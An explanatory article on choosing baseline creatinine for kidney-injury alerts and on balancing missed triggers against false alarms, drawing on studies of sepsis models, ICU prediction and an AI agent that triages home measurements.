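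The draft covers the baseline in more detail. KDIGO (2026) asked reviewers whether they agreed that doctors should establish a baseline for every patient with suspected kidney injury and, in adults, choose it by working down a ranked list. Until the final version appears, a hospital has to write its own list.

### Six baselines for one patient

The word "presume" in the 2012 criteria is open to wide interpretation. Emergency patients rarely have a result from the previous week, so researchers have used several substitutes.

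In *Handling of longitudinal creatinine data to define acute kidney injury*, Miyamoto, Sugawara and colleagues (2026) use the latest outpatient creatinine result from 7 to 365 days before admission for patients who arrive with acute kidney injury. For patients who develop it in hospital, they use the lowest result of the previous 7 days to detect a 1.5-fold rise and the lowest of the previous 2 days to detect a rise of 0.3 mg/dL. *Incidence, time trends and predictors of acute kidney injury* (2026), a study of the Stockholm region, uses the median of all outpatient results from the year before admission. *A machine-learning-derived online prediction model based on inflammatory and nutritional composite indicators* (2026) uses the first result after admission but acknowledges that this may not be the true baseline. An Italian study, *Acute kidney injury in hospitalized patients with real-life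 analysis of incidence*, uses the lowest result of the whole hospital stay.

The last method needs no earlier result. Researchers assume that the patient's kidneys used to filter 75 mL/min/1.73 m² and work backwards to the creatinine that would give this figure. The usual equation is

*filtration rate = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 (× 0.742 for women)*

If the woman is 60, the answer is 0.78 mg/dL.

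To see how the methods differ, suppose her four outpatient creatinine results over the past year were 0.57, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.63, in that order. Her creatinine was 0.80 when she came in last night and 0.76 this morning, after fluids. It will fall to 0.56 on her sixth day in hospital.

| Baseline | Value, mg/dL | 0.90 as a multiple | KDIGO stage at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of outpatient results over a year | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1 |
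| Latest outpatient result | 0.63 | 1.43 | None |
| First result after admission | 0.80 | 1.13 | None |
| Lowest of the previous 7 days | 0.76 | 1.18 | None |
| Back-calculated from a filtration rate of 75 | 0.78 | 1.15 | None |
| Lowest of the whole stay | 0.56 | 1.61 | 1, but nobody can know this until day 6 |

Of the five baselines that staff could calculate at 14:00, only the yearly median puts her at stage 1. With the latest outpatient result as the baseline, she misses stage 1 by 0.03 mg/dL, which is less than the noise in a single test. A median is the safer choice because one odd result hardly changes it.

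The lowest result of the stay suits researchers studying completed admissions, and some evaluations of AI systems use it too. *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model* (2026) tested a system that predicts kidney injury in intensive care. For the older records, the researchers used the lowest result of the stay as the baseline, corrected for weight. For the newer cohort, doctors confirmed each patient's stage by hand after discharge. A hospital buying such a system should ask how its developers decided who had a kidney injury, because ward staff cannot reproduce a baseline that depends on results from later in the stay.

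Using the lowest earlier result as the baseline also tends to pick out values that were low by chance. In *AKI and Mortality in Children Hospitalized With Malnutrition*, Batte, Namugumya and colleagues (2026) used the lowest result of the stay for most of 185 Ugandan children, whose median creatinine was 0.3 mg/dL. By the KDIGO criteria, under which a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 was enough to qualify, 45.4% had a kidney injury. These children were no more likely to die than the rest once the researchers allowed for other factors. When they also required a peak of at least 0.4, the share fell to 23.2%, and those children had about four times the odds of dying, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 11.8.

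Using the lowest result of the past 7 days as the baseline has a milder form of the same fault. The 15% reference change value for creatinine applies to a comparison between two single results. If a stable patient is tested every day and the trigger compares each result with the lowest of the previous seven, chance alone will produce a rise of more than 15% in about one test in nine. The rate would be about one in 40 if the trigger compared each result with a single earlier one.

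### Children whose first result was already high

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A novel age-norm–capped baseline serum creatinine approach for acute kidney injury diagnosis*, measured how much the baseline matters. They took the records of 3,021 children in intensive care at one Chinese hospital and classified each child twice from the same creatinine results. One baseline was the child's first result in intensive care. The other was that result capped at the upper limit of normal for the child's age.

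Replacing the admission baseline with the ceiling raised the share of children who met the KDIGO criteria for kidney injury from 27.4% to 41.7%, a difference of about 430 children. Under two other sets of criteria, designed for children, the share rose from 27.5% to 38.7% and from 32.6% to 55.1%.

In the researchers' example, a child with a true baseline creatinine of 0.4 mg/dL arrives with 1.0. That is 2.5 times baseline, which is stage 2 under KDIGO, though the researchers count it as stage 3 under one of the paediatric criteria. Suppose the next result is 1.2 and the upper limit for the child's age is 0.5.

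| Baseline | Rise to 1.2 | KDIGO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Admission value, 1.0 | Up by 0.2, or 1.2 times | None |
| Admission value with the ceiling, 0.5 | 2.4 times | 2 |
| True baseline, 0.4 | 3.0 times | 3 |

The 20% rise from the admission value would still exceed a trigger set at the 15% reference change value. But the reviewer would see a small change in a child whose kidneys had lost most of their function.

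The study can't show which rate is right because there was no independent diagnosis to compare with, so Du and colleagues looked at deaths. Every KDIGO stage was associated with a higher risk of death when they used the ceiling as the baseline, but only stage 1 was when they used the admission value. The chance that their statistical model ranked a child who died above one who survived rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79. They used each child's worst stage from the whole stay, so the result doesn't show how well either baseline works on the first day.

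The ceiling helps only when the admission result is above normal. The woman's 0.80 was within the reference interval, so it would remain her baseline and the trigger would not fire.

### Slow drift

A patient's creatinine can also rise in steps that are each too small to notice.

| Result, mg/dL | Change from the previous result | Change from the first result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | | |
| 0.90 | +12.5% | +12.5% |
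| 1.01 | +12% | +26% |
| 1.14 | +13% | +43% |
| 1.28 | +12% | +60% |

No change from one result to the next exceeds the 15% limit. If the patient is a man, every creatinine result is also within a typical reference interval, which runs up to about 1.35. But once his creatinine settles at 1.28, he has lost nearly 40% of his kidney filtration.

Whether the KDIGO criteria catch this drift depends on how often he has a blood test. With daily tests, the largest rise over 48 hours is 0.27, just under the limit, but the fifth result is 1.6 times the lowest of the past 7 days, which meets the criteria. With a test every three days, the 7-day window includes only the two previous results, and the ratio never exceeds 1.27. With monthly tests, the window contains no earlier results. A median over the past year also fails if it is recalculated with each new result, because after four monthly results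 it has risen to 0.96 and the fifth is only 1.34 times that. A fixed baseline of 0.80 works at any interval, and with a 15% limit it would catch the drift at the third result.

Sawhney and colleagues deal with this by adding longer windows to the KDIGO comparisons. They look for a 50% rise over the median result from the previous 8 to 90 days or, if there are no tests in that period, from the previous 91 to 365 days. Many hospital alerts already look back as far as a year, according to their study of kidney recovery.

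Some researchers deliberately leave out gradual change. *Quantifying Change in Proteinuria After Acute Kidney Injury*, which followed people with chronic kidney disease, ignored results from their annual visits so as not to count slow decline as an acute injury. Comparing each result with only the previous one, as Røys and colleagues advise for gradual shifts, also leaves out slow decline. This makes sense for someone whose kidneys are ageing. For a patient on a drug that can damage the kidneys, though, slow decline may be the harm that the trigger is meant to catch. Slow decline can also make a dose of metformin too high, just as sudden decline can.

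Software can create the same blind spot. If an AI system reruns after every result and each run replaces the value from the time of the original recommendation, the trigger compares each result only with the one before it. A dosing program would keep lowering the dose as kidney function declined, without prompting anyone to check whether the drug was injuring the kidneys.

### What the trigger should compare

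A trigger therefore needs both comparisons, each with its own limit. For creatinine, a workable pair would be:

- a rise of at least 25% above the usual baseline, which the hospital fixes when it accepts the recommendation;
- a change of more than 15%, up or down, from the recommendation-time value, which moves only when a person has re-checked the treatment.

The 25% figure has some support from Soliman and colleagues, who propose a 25% rise within 7 days as a sign of acute decline in people with chronic kidney disease. They cite work on more than 711,000 patient records in which using that limit detected 40% more episodes than using KDIGO's. The table applies the pair to the cases so far, with the limits above.

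| Patient | Usual baseline | Recommendation-time value | New result | Against usual baseline | Against recommendation-time value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on vancomycin | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.90 | +50%, fires | +18%, fires |
| The same woman, if already at 0.90 by 08:00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.93 | +55%, fires | +3%, silent |
| Man with a steady kidney injury | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +100%, fires | 0%, silent |
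| The same man, recovering | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | +20%, silent | −40%, fires |
| Slow drift, if software resets the value | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.28 | +60%, fires | +12%, silent |

The third row is a spurious alert, because the dose already allows for the injury. The reviewer can prevent it by recording that she has accepted a creatinine of 2.0 for this order, and the software can then skip the baseline comparison until the patient recovers or gets worse. The second row shows that the software should also compare against the usual baseline at 08:00, before the first dose, which would have caught the problem six hours earlier. The evidence for this design is arithmetic on invented cases, not a trial.

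### Patients with no earlier results

Many patients have no usual baseline on record, including up to 75% of hospitalised children, according to *Acute Kidney Injury Diagnostic Accuracy and Implications of Different Baseline Creatinine Equations*.

Miyamoto and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed method for these patients. They warn that back-calculating a baseline from a filtration rate of 75 may count too many kidney injuries, since many older people have a rate below 60. An 80-year-old man with a long-standing rate of 45 has a creatinine of about 1.50, but the equation gives him a baseline of 0.96. His creatinine on arrival is 1.56 times that baseline, so the software reports a stage 1 injury although his kidney function has not changed. For the woman, the same equation gave a baseline that was too high. In *Authors' reply to*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) respond to a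 letter criticising their use of the method. They defend it as reasonable for patients without chronic kidney disease, which is hard to establish in someone who has never had a test.

Another option is to drop the ratio and wait for a rise within 48 hours. The Stockholm study does this when a baseline is missing. *Admission-based predictors of in-hospital AKI in HFrEF* (2026), on patients with heart failure, does it for everyone to avoid counting old kidney disease as a new injury. This suits a study of injuries that begin in hospital, but as a safety trigger it would miss a patient who arrives with failing kidneys and stays at the same level.

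For children, the equation study found that a formula using age and a creatinine result from the hospital stay scored 66% for accuracy, against 34% for an older formula. Many baselines would still be wrong, and a second blood test may help more. Batte and colleagues found that the diagnosis predicted death after adjustment when they compared repeated results with an estimated baseline, but not when they compared a single admission result with the same estimate.

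Miyamoto and colleagues advise researchers to try two or more assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes, and a ward can do the same. For a 60-year-old woman with no earlier creatinine result, 0.90 is 1.15 times the back-calculated baseline of 0.78 but 1.53 times 0.59, the bottom of the normal range. Only the second ratio reaches KDIGO's threshold of 1.5, so staff should repeat the creatinine before the 20:00 dose and ask her family doctor for old results. They can also measure her urine output, since that KDIGO criterion needs no baseline. If she weighs 60 kg, the limit is 30 mL an hour. But few wards outside intensive care and kidney units measure urine every hour, as Chen, Gue and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine learning prediction of moderate‐to‐severe acute kidney injury after ICU admission*.

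### Treatments that shift the baseline

SGLT2 inhibitors, which treat diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, often raise creatinine a little at first, as lisinopril does. Soliman and colleagues say that the early fall in kidney filtration usually levels off and that doctors should not automatically treat it as a new kidney injury. Creatinine that keeps rising, or low blood pressure, would suggest an injury.

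Once the creatinine has settled at a new level, the old baseline causes false alarms. If a man's usual value was 1.0 and an SGLT2 inhibitor has moved it to 1.2, random variation will set off a trigger at 1.25. But if the hospital raises the baseline with each new drug, it will miss the total decline in kidney function.

Cancer trials have a simpler rule. According to SWOG's *Guidelines for grading Baseline Abnormalities* (2023), written for staff of an American trials network, side effects of an earlier treatment are measured from the value before that treatment began. A hospital could likewise store one baseline per drug. The man's vancomycin baseline would be 1.2, his level when it started, and the baseline for his SGLT2 inhibitor would stay at 1.0.

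Retained fluid and muscle loss also lower creatinine, which hides kidney injuries, as Mahmoud and colleagues explain. A 60 kg woman contains roughly 30 litres of water. If she retains 6 litres of intravenous fluid, the same amount of creatinine is spread through 36 litres, and a true 0.90 reads as 0.75. If she has lost muscle after weeks in bed, a baseline from before her illness may also be too high.

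For patients like these, the KDIGO draft suggests measuring cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle. Inflammation and steroids can distort that level, and both are common in hospital. Cystatin C also needs its own baseline, and few patients have had an earlier test.

### Results from another laboratory

An outpatient baseline often comes from a different laboratory, and the reference change value allows for random error but not for a constant difference between two methods. Even one hospital may use several methods. The Stockholm researchers, for example, combined results from the main laboratory and from blood-gas machines in emergency and intensive care units. Some analysers use the Jaffe reaction, an older chemical method that also reacts with other substances, including glucose and ketones.

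A small constant difference between methods matters most when creatinine is low. If the hospital's method reads 0.10 mg/dL higher than the clinic's, the woman's healthy 0.60 shows as 0.70. This 17% rise sets off a 15% trigger though her kidneys haven't changed. If the hospital's method reads 0.10 lower, her real rise to 0.90 shows as 0.80, which is 1.33 times baseline and below the KDIGO limit.

The 25% limit against the usual baseline leaves some room for this, since it puts her trigger at 0.75, but the 15% limit against the recommendation-time value does not. Staff should therefore send both samples for the 15% comparison to the same analyser. The record should name the laboratory and method beside each result. The software also has to convert units, because many laboratories outside the United States would report her 0.60 as 53 µmol/L.

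## Missed triggers against spurious alerts

A trigger that fires when creatinine moves more than 15% from its value at the time of the recommendation will fire on about one test in 20 even if the patient's kidneys have not changed. A limit of 25% would prevent nearly all of these spurious alerts, but the hospital would miss more early kidney injuries. Every trigger involves this trade-off. The best setting depends on how rare the danger is, how much harm a miss does, and whether staff keep responding after a run of false alarms.

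### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Imminent deterioration can be rare even in intensive care. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) used old records from a Boston hospital to predict, hour by hour, whether a patient would die, start a drug to support blood pressure or go onto a ventilator within 24 hours. Only 2.8% of the hourly checks were followed by one of these events in that time.

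The figure is useful as an illustration but not for much more. It counts deterioration, which is different from a treatment becoming unsafe. The total of 5.7 million checks also doesn't match the described method, because 74,822 stays with checks from hour 6 to hour 48 could produce only about 3.2 million.

At that rate, 28 of every 1,000 checks come before a real danger and 972 are harmless. The table compares two invented triggers.

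| Per 1,000 checks | Sensitive trigger (sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%) | Strict trigger (sensitivity 50%, specificity 98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 22 | 14 |
| Dangers missed | 6 | 14 |
| False alarms | 97 | 19 |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 42% |

The trigger in the earlier invented hospital also had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its positive predictive value was 30% because danger was present at 5% of doses. If danger were present in only 0.28% of checks, as it might be on a quiet ward, the same trigger would catch about two dangers in 1,000 checks and raise about 100 false alarms. A hospital that copies a trigger from intensive care to its ordinary wards should expect more false alarms for each danger caught.

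Sadanandan's model did worse than the hypothetical strict trigger. At its chosen cut-off, it caught 26.6% of the dangers with a specificity of 97.7%, or about 8 catches, 21 misses and 22 false alarms per 1,000 checks. The misses are less serious than they look because one event can account for up to 24 hourly checks, and a ward may need only one alert among them.

A model can be accurate overall and still miss most triggers. In *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, Albouq and Aslam (2026) trained a model to predict a patient's next-day SOFA score from the previous three days' data, and counted a predicted rise of 2 points or more as a warning. The model flagged 19 of the 733 cases in which the score rose that much, and raised 34 false alarms among 4,181 stable cases. It was right 84.8% of the time, slightly less than the 85.1% it would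 have scored by never giving a warning.

The model relied almost entirely on the latest day's measurements, so it rarely predicted a jump. It still ranked a patient who was about to deteriorate above a stable one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A lower cut-off, such as a predicted rise of half a point, would have caught more of the 733 but raised more false alarms.

### A cut-off based on costs

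Let p be the probability that a recommended treatment is no longer safe. C_miss is the harm that a re-check would have prevented, less the cost of doing it, and C_false is the cost of re-checking a treatment that turns out to be sound. If nobody re-checks, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If somebody does, it is (1 − p) × C_false. A re-check is therefore worth doing when

*p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false*

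which rearranges to

*p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)*

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for a re-check is 1/21, or 4.8%. Staff should then re-check the woman's vancomycin even if there is only a one in 20 chance that the dose is unsafe.

If one miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the sensitive trigger does better than the strict one. Per 1,000 checks, it produces 97 false alarms and 5.6 misses, a weighted total of about 209, against 299 for the strict trigger. The total would be 972 for re-checking every time and 560 for never re-checking. The strict trigger does better only if a miss counts as less than about nine false alarms.

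A hospital that switches from the strict trigger to the sensitive one catches about 8 more dangers but gets about 78 more false alarms. About 10% of the new alerts are therefore real, which is above the 4.8% cut-off. The average of 19% is the wrong figure for this decision because it includes dangers that the strict trigger would have caught anyway.

By the formula, it is sometimes better to review every patient every day than to wait for a trigger. In Albouq and Aslam's data, 15% of the cases came before a real deterioration, three times the cut-off. With a missed deterioration weighted 20 times as heavily as a spurious alert, the model's errors add up to about 14,300 units, compared with 4,181 if every patient had been reviewed daily.

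The ratio of 1 to 20 is invented, and a hospital would struggle to measure its own. It can time a pharmacist's re-check, but the harm of a miss varies with the drug and with how soon the next dose is due. The hospital should at least choose a ratio openly, because every cut-off implies one. Some researchers choose the cut-off that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. When danger is present in 2.8% of checks, this amounts to treating a miss as about 35 times as bad as a false alarm.

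The formula also needs true probabilities, and a model's score may not be one. Sadanandan's model raised an alert at a score of 0.47, but only 25% of the alerts were real. A single correction factor reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 21 percentage points to 2. Sadanandan fitted and tested the factor on the same data, so the gap would probably be larger for new patients.

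### Many tests at once

False alarms also become more common as more results can set off a trigger. A reference interval leaves out 5% of healthy people by design. If a healthy patient has 20 tests with independent results, the chance that all of them fall inside their intervals is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so 64% of such patients have at least one flagged result.

Real results are not independent. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, both reflect the amount of red cells, so they tend to be abnormal together. Fewer patients therefore have a flag, but those who do have more of them. The average is still one flag for every 20 results, so a ward that runs 20 tests a day on each of 25 patients would see about 25 flags a day even if all of them were healthy.

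A laboratory could cut the 64% chance of at least one spurious result among 20 tests to 5% by widening each interval from 95% to 99.7%. For changes in creatinine, that would raise the limit from 15% to about 23%. A patient whose creatinine had truly risen by 25% would then exceed the limit about six times in ten instead of nine. Watching fewer results would also reduce spurious alerts, while missing fewer real changes than wider intervals would. If only creatinine can set off the vancomycin trigger, chance findings in the other 19 tests cannot cause a spurious alert.

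### What false alarms do to attention

The fiftieth false alarm of the week probably does more harm than the first, but the cost formula counts them equally. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which clinicians who got more alerts per visit paid less attention to each one. It also describes a large academic medical centre whose new system sent staff an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

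Override rates, the usual evidence of alert fatigue, are high. The same review reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates that can exceed 90% for decision-support alerts more broadly, and describes how dismissal can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook true alerts too. If staff dismissed 87% of alerts regardless of content, they would act on only about 3 of the 22 dangers that the sensitive trigger catches.

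An overridden alert may still have been correct, and the clinician may not have ignored it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. For 650 of those overrides, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those steps are close to what a re-check should be, though the figures do not show how often clinicians followed through.

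An alert can also be accurate but irrelevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, therefore judged accuracy and relevance separately when they evaluated medication alerts at a German university hospital. "Creatinine 100% above baseline" is accurate for the man with a steady kidney injury, but his vancomycin dose already accounts for the raised creatinine.

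The cost formula can include lost attention. Suppose that every 20 false alarms lead staff to dismiss one real alert that they would otherwise have acted on. Each false alarm then counts as 1 unit for the wasted time and another for its share of the missed alert, so C_false doubles and the cut-off rises to 2/22, or 9.1%. About 10% of the extra alerts from the sensitive trigger are real, so they are barely worth having. If ten false alarms are enough to lose one real alert, the cut-off is 13% and the strict trigger is better.

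Nobody seems to have measured how many extra spurious alerts come with each missed trigger avoided. Limited evidence suggests that staff respond well when alerts are few. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) cites a ward surveillance system that produced 0.4 alerts per clinician per shift, and clinical action followed 88% of its accurate alerts. But the system may also have been better than others at picking alerts worth acting on.

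### The Epic sepsis models

The most studied hospital warning is for sepsis. Epic released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had a 0.63 chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled three outside evaluations and found 0.65.

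*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, at the standard alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in hospital inpatients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, so for every 1,000 the model caught 23 cases, missed 47 and raised about 170 false alarms. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's response that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them.

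These results no longer apply to many hospitals. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which a hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Version 2 had higher ranking scores in all four systems, at 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

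Most of the sepsis prediction model's alerts are still false. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area.

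| Evaluation of version 2 | Unit counted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Encounter | 60% (set in advance) | 13–26% | 3–7 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Encounter | 82% | 11% | 8 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Hospitalisation | 62% | 14.5% | 6 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Individual prediction | Not comparable | 4% | 24 |

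The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In the count by hospitalisation, a patient counts as one true or false alarm however often her score crosses the threshold. This count uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else, so it leaves out false alarms in the sepsis patients before those eight hours. The count by prediction checks whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. The ranking score fell from 0.86 in the count by hospitalisation to 0.62 in the count by prediction.

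Wong and colleagues found the same gap. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one at any time in the stay. A hospital buying a trigger should therefore ask the vendor whether it counted cases within 12 hours or at any time in the stay.

The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital cannot safely copy a threshold from elsewhere. An alert's positive predictive value also depends on how the danger is defined. Dutta and colleagues found a value of 11.4% under the definition most researchers use and 6.8% under one that the US government uses to rate hospital quality.

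Dutta's and Tuttle's teams both ran the model silently, so it produced scores that staff did not see. This is a practical way to count missed triggers, which leave no entry in an alert log. Wong and colleagues had to use data from after the launch. An alert could therefore have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that made a patient count as a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. They note that the number of sepsis cases did not rise after the launch, which makes a large effect less likely.

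All of these figures concern sepsis, and a trigger tied to one drug may do better or worse. They show that a model can become much better at ranking patients by risk and still raise several false alarms for each true one, because sepsis affects only a few per cent of patients.

### An AI agent that reads home measurements

Some newer systems check the patient's record before deciding whether a measurement should trigger an alert. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested one called Sentinel on 500 home readings of blood pressure, oxygen level and weight from 340 patients with chronic illnesses. Most of the researchers work for AnsibleHealth, the company that built Sentinel. The system runs on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic, and can look up diagnoses, drugs, past readings and notes. Six clinicians also graded the readings, with three grading each one,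 and the study treated the majority vote as the correct answer for 467 of them.

Kim and colleagues compared the agent with two simple rules, one that used fixed thresholds and one that checked each reading against the patient's previous 30 days. The last two rows of the table apply the cost formula to their counts.

| | AI agent | Fixed thresholds | Patient's own 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 104 readings that needed action within a day | 92 | 102 | 19 |
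| Missed | 12 | 2 | 85 |
| False alarms, of 363 other readings | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 41% | 46% |
| Cost if a miss equals 20 false alarms | 292 | 188 | 1,722 |
| Cost if a miss equals 5 false alarms | 112 | 158 | 447 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent strikes the best balance, but this is true only if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the crude thresholds do better because they missed only two readings. The argument for the agent is therefore that a team dealing with 250 alerts from 467 readings may not look carefully at all of them.

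The personal rule failed for the same reason a resetting baseline fails with creatinine. When a patient's readings had been abnormal for weeks, the 30-day average shifted toward them, so the rule treated the next abnormal reading as normal.

The clinicians' vote is an unreliable standard. Pairs of them gave the same grade only 59.7% of the time, and all three agreed on 42.8% of the readings. Two other physicians re-graded the 17 cases that the agent had placed at least two levels above the vote on the four-level severity scale. After discussion, they judged the vote too low in all 17. But they could see the agent's reasoning, which may have swayed them, and nobody re-graded the 12 misses. The test used past readings, so it can't show whether patients would have fared better with the agent.

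### Alerts about treatments that no longer fit

Most alerts flag abnormal patients. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, instead flagged treatment decisions that were unusual for the patient's condition, which is closer to what a re-check trigger needs. Although the work reappeared online in 2026, its records date from 2002 to 2006.

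The researchers trained models on heart surgery patients to estimate, for each drug or test, how likely doctors were to order it given the patient's condition. The anomaly score is 1 minus that probability. If 95% of similar patients would no longer be on a drug, continuing it scores 0.95. Fifteen physicians judged 222 alerts. Three physicians reviewed each alert, and it counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful.

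The share of true alerts rose from 25% for the weakest anomalies to 66% for the strongest. Alerts about missing laboratory tests had the highest share, at 66%. Alerts about drugs that doctors had continued unexpectedly, the kind most relevant to an outdated recommendation, were true 49% of the time. One useful alert concerned a thyroid drug that a patient had taken before surgery. The hospital order covered one week, and nobody renewed it when the patient stayed longer. One false alert recommended heparin for a patient who was going back to surgery because of bleeding, which only the progress notes recorded.

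The rates probably overstate how well the alerts perform, because the researchers favoured high-scoring alerts and patients with several alerts when they chose the 222. They also did not count the errors that the models missed. Because the models flag unusual decisions, they may flag good ones and will miss a mistake that every doctor in the hospital makes.

### Ways to reduce false alarms, and what they cost

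The improvement with the fewest drawbacks is to repair alerts that fire because of a design fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Fixing faults like this does not lower sensitivity. Every other way of reducing spurious alerts misses some dangers or detects them late, or depends on staff to keep it up to date.

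A hospital can require an abnormal value to last, or to appear twice, before it triggers a re-check. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a proposed control system for clinical AI agents that nobody has yet tried in live care, gives the example of a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. Hauskrecht and colleagues used the lower of two anomaly scores taken a day apart, so a decision had to look unusual on both days to raise an alert.

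For creatinine, a confirming test cuts chance alarms at the 15% limit from about one in 20 to one in 100. Two independent comparisons would cut them to one in 400, but both new results are compared with the same morning value, so if that value was low by chance, it affects both comparisons. Confirming also delays the decision. If the laboratory repeats the woman's test at 17:00, the pharmacist still has three hours before the 20:00 dose. Had the first result come at 19:30, waiting for a second would have meant either delaying the dose or giving it unchecked.

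Averaging over time can also delay a needed alert. Subaharan and colleagues tested an agent that adds 30% of the current hour's risk to 70% of the previous hour's running score. In their made-up ward cases, this gave a smoother warning than reacting to each reading. But if a patient jumped from no risk to the maximum, the score would not reach the level for calling for help until the third hourly reading.

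A trigger can require two signs of the same danger, such as a rise in creatinine and a fall in urine output. Suppose each sign alone is as good as the sensitive trigger and their errors are independent.

| Per 1,000 checks | One sign | Both signs required | Either sign enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 22 | 18 | 27 |
| Dangers missed | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 97 | 10 | 185 |
| Cost if a miss equals 20 false alarms | 209 | 211 | 207 |

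The costs of the two rules are almost identical, but staff see 28 alerts when the trigger requires both signs and 212 when either is enough. Requiring both is clearly better once the attention staff lose to alerts is counted. In practice the signs overlap, which makes the gain smaller, and staff often haven't measured the second one. A trigger that needs hourly urine output would not fire for most patients on ordinary wards.

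A model can also weigh the signs instead of counting them. When Sadanandan added radiology reports to vital signs and laboratory results, the average positive predictive value across all cut-offs rose from about 14% to 19%, although the reports alone had almost no predictive value.

The alerts most likely to prevent serious harm can interrupt staff while the rest go to a list. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a three-level system at one specialty hospital stopped 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% with a warning and 1.0% with a reminder. The mandatory figure is high partly because those alerts presumably block the prescription. Reminders made up about 42% of all alerts but stopped almost no prescriptions.

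Sending alerts to a low tier therefore leads to nearly as many missed dangers as sending none, unless someone is assigned to read them. If a pharmacist reviews the low-tier list twice a day, a creatinine rise of 16% could reasonably go there. The woman's rise of 50%, with a dose due in six hours, should go to someone's phone.

Many hospitals silence an alert for some hours after it fires. Wong and colleagues calculated that eight hours of silence would greatly reduce the number of sepsis alerts but leave their accuracy just as poor. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, silencing lowered the ranking score from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients developing sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then silences the alerts that would have come at the right time. The method may also explain part of the drop, because silencing removes the high scores that separated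 these patients from the others.

In that simulation, an alert silenced later ones as soon as it fired, whether or not anyone had looked at the patient. A re-check trigger can instead be silenced only after someone records a re-check, as with the man whose creatinine was steady at 2.0, and only until the value changes again. This design is untested, and it depends on staff recording what they accepted.

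*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a narrow alert that warned prescribers when they ordered certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts, a much lower share than is usual for interaction warnings. Nearly all of the overrides, 845 of 882, concerned patients who had taken such a painkiller before. For everyone else, the override rate was about 4%.

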